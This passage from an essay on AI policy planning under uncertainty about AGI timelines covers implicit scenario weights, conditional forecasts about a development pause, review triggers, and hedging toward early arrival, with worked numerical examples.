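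The Bayesian argument is stronger when an organisation makes many choices. Suppose one government department refuses a precaution that would pay for itself if the chance of AGI by 2032 were above 5%, while another buys one that would pay for itself only if the chance were above 40%. If both departments have the same values, no single probability could justify both choices, and the government could get more protection for its money by moving funds from the second department to the first. It helps to write down the probability at which each decision would change, even if nobody will state a probability for AGI.

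### Scenarios and their hidden weights

Many planners use *scenarios*, descriptions of several different futures, instead of probabilities. The Government Office for Science published five for 2030. In two, AI progress slows, in two it continues, and in one, "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The report says that estimating the likelihood of each is outside its scope. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

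That can expose weaknesses that planners would miss if they used a single forecast. A plan to retrain office workers may look sensible in "Augmented Growth", where AI creates many new roles, but fail in "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces people from most tasks. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of AGI the same way. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely either is.

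But a scenario's readers still have to decide how much attention it deserves. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and say that planning for several scenarios is essential. If a workshop gives each scenario equal time, it gives these implicit weights:

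| | Slower progress | Progress continues | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five British scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Four OECD scenarios | 50% | 25% | 25% |

These numbers come from how the authors divided up the future, and nobody argued for them. The authors weren't trying to divide the future by likelihood. To make the original British set in 2023, the team combined the extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 possible futures, removed the incoherent ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. Many readers of *AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and took a single scenario for a prediction.

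Even calling a scenario "plausible" requires a rough judgment of its probability, since the authors have to leave some futures out. A list of scenarios without probabilities also can't show how the evidence has changed. In the OECD's "stalls" scenario, AI's abilities stay about the same after 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra have since made that very hard to believe, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

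Scenario writers have a good reason not to publish one set of probabilities, because users might then plan only for the most likely future. Lempert and his colleagues' method brings in probabilities later. Analysts first test a plan against many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, and look for what the failures have in common. Only then do they ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. In the example of the two programmes, they would find that the small one is the wrong choice if the chance of AGI by 2032 is above 37.5%. Decision-makers would still have to judge whether the chance is above or below 37.5%, but that is much easier than agreeing on a whole distribution.

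### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Decision-makers also want to know what their own actions would change. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how timelines would vary with investment levels or diplomatic agreements.

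These questions are easy to misread. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one, and governments are much more likely to pause development if they see that it is on the fast path. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance of a pause | AGI by 2032 with a pause | AGI by 2032 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Slow path | 10% | 5% | 10% |

A pause makes AGI by 2032 less likely on either path. But if a forecaster hears only that governments have paused, they should conclude that AI is probably on the fast path. The chance of AGI by 2032 is then

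(0.5 × 0.8 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5%) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 54%

If they hear that governments haven't paused, the same calculation gives about 23%. Somebody who compared 54% with 23% would think a pause brings AGI closer. To find the effect of the policy, we have to work out what would happen if governments paused regardless of which path AI was on. This gives 32.5% with a pause and 45% without one. Researchers could get closer to this in a survey by asking about a pause that starts next month for reasons unrelated to AI's progress.

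Forecasts can also influence the conditions they assume. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Chip companies came to use it as a shared target because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind. A confident forecast of early AGI may similarly attract investment that brings AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

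### Triggers for changing the plan

Planners can also agree in advance on what evidence would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

Both triggers need more work before anyone could use them. METR's tests in May were reliable only for tasks of up to 16 hours, so the first trigger requires tests with longer tasks. For the second, someone has to decide whether "50% of AI research" refers to hours of work, lines of code or decisions about what to study. An AI company could pass 50% on code years before it passed 50% on decisions. AI companies also hold most of the evidence and may not want to share it.

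Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of those achievements. They think that people can't specify the right thresholds or responses far enough ahead. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which is a reason to check its advice. The advice is mostly coherent, because a trigger can require officials to review the plan without dictating the result. However, officials who don't want to act can meet, discuss the evidence and decide that it isn't very significant.

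A trigger also has to come early enough. If a country needs four years to build a new unemployment insurance system and the trigger comes two years before mass layoffs, waiting for it leaves workers without cover for two years. Sarma and colleagues accept this point and want governments to prepare funding and retraining programmes beforehand. They also admit that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be little time to observe anything before the most important decisions have to be made.

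### Acting before anyone knows the date

In the Forethought essay, Ord warns against a mistake that he thinks is common in government. A minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2045 credible may feel free to assume whichever suits their plans, when those plans have to allow for both dates, even the inconvenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts find that credible too.

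The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty has gone. Waiting often makes sense when an answer is coming, but Ord thinks people are very unlikely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is almost here. By then, only the crudest responses would be available.

He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. A simple model shows how much more. Suppose that a fund divides its money between work that helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years and work that helps only if it arrives later. Each doubling of the money for either kind adds the same amount of value. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, and let preparation count *w* times as much in that case. The best share for early arrival is then

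pw / (pw + 1 − p)

With Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, the fund should give early arrival 20% of its money if preparation counts equally in both cases, 33% if it counts twice as much for early arrival, and 50% if it counts four times as much. At 50%, work for later arrival gets 37.5% less money than the 80% share it would get under equal weighting. The fund bears that loss if AI comes later, which has a four-in-five chance. Putting all the money into early arrival would not be a hedge, because it would leave nothing for later arrival.

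Choosing *w* is the hard part. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution. The harm from preparing too much is also harder to see than the harm from preparing too little, because it is spread out. Hasty regulation, for example, could protect large companies from smaller rivals, or discourage research without anyone knowing what it would have found. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring government staff who can evaluate AI systems. Little is lost if AGI then arrives late, though the measures may not be ready if it arrives very early.

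Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival. He worries that some people who already work on AI risk may instead be betting on an early date. If that date passes without incident, they may have less influence when AI does become transformative. Plans made for today's world may also no longer work. By 2035, for example, there could be different leading companies, and American limits on chip exports could have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry.

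Some of the most valuable projects take a long time. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after they allowed for the chance that AI arrives first. In the other half, they should switch to something quicker, partly because an extra person can do more for AI safety now than later, when the field is likely to have more people and money.
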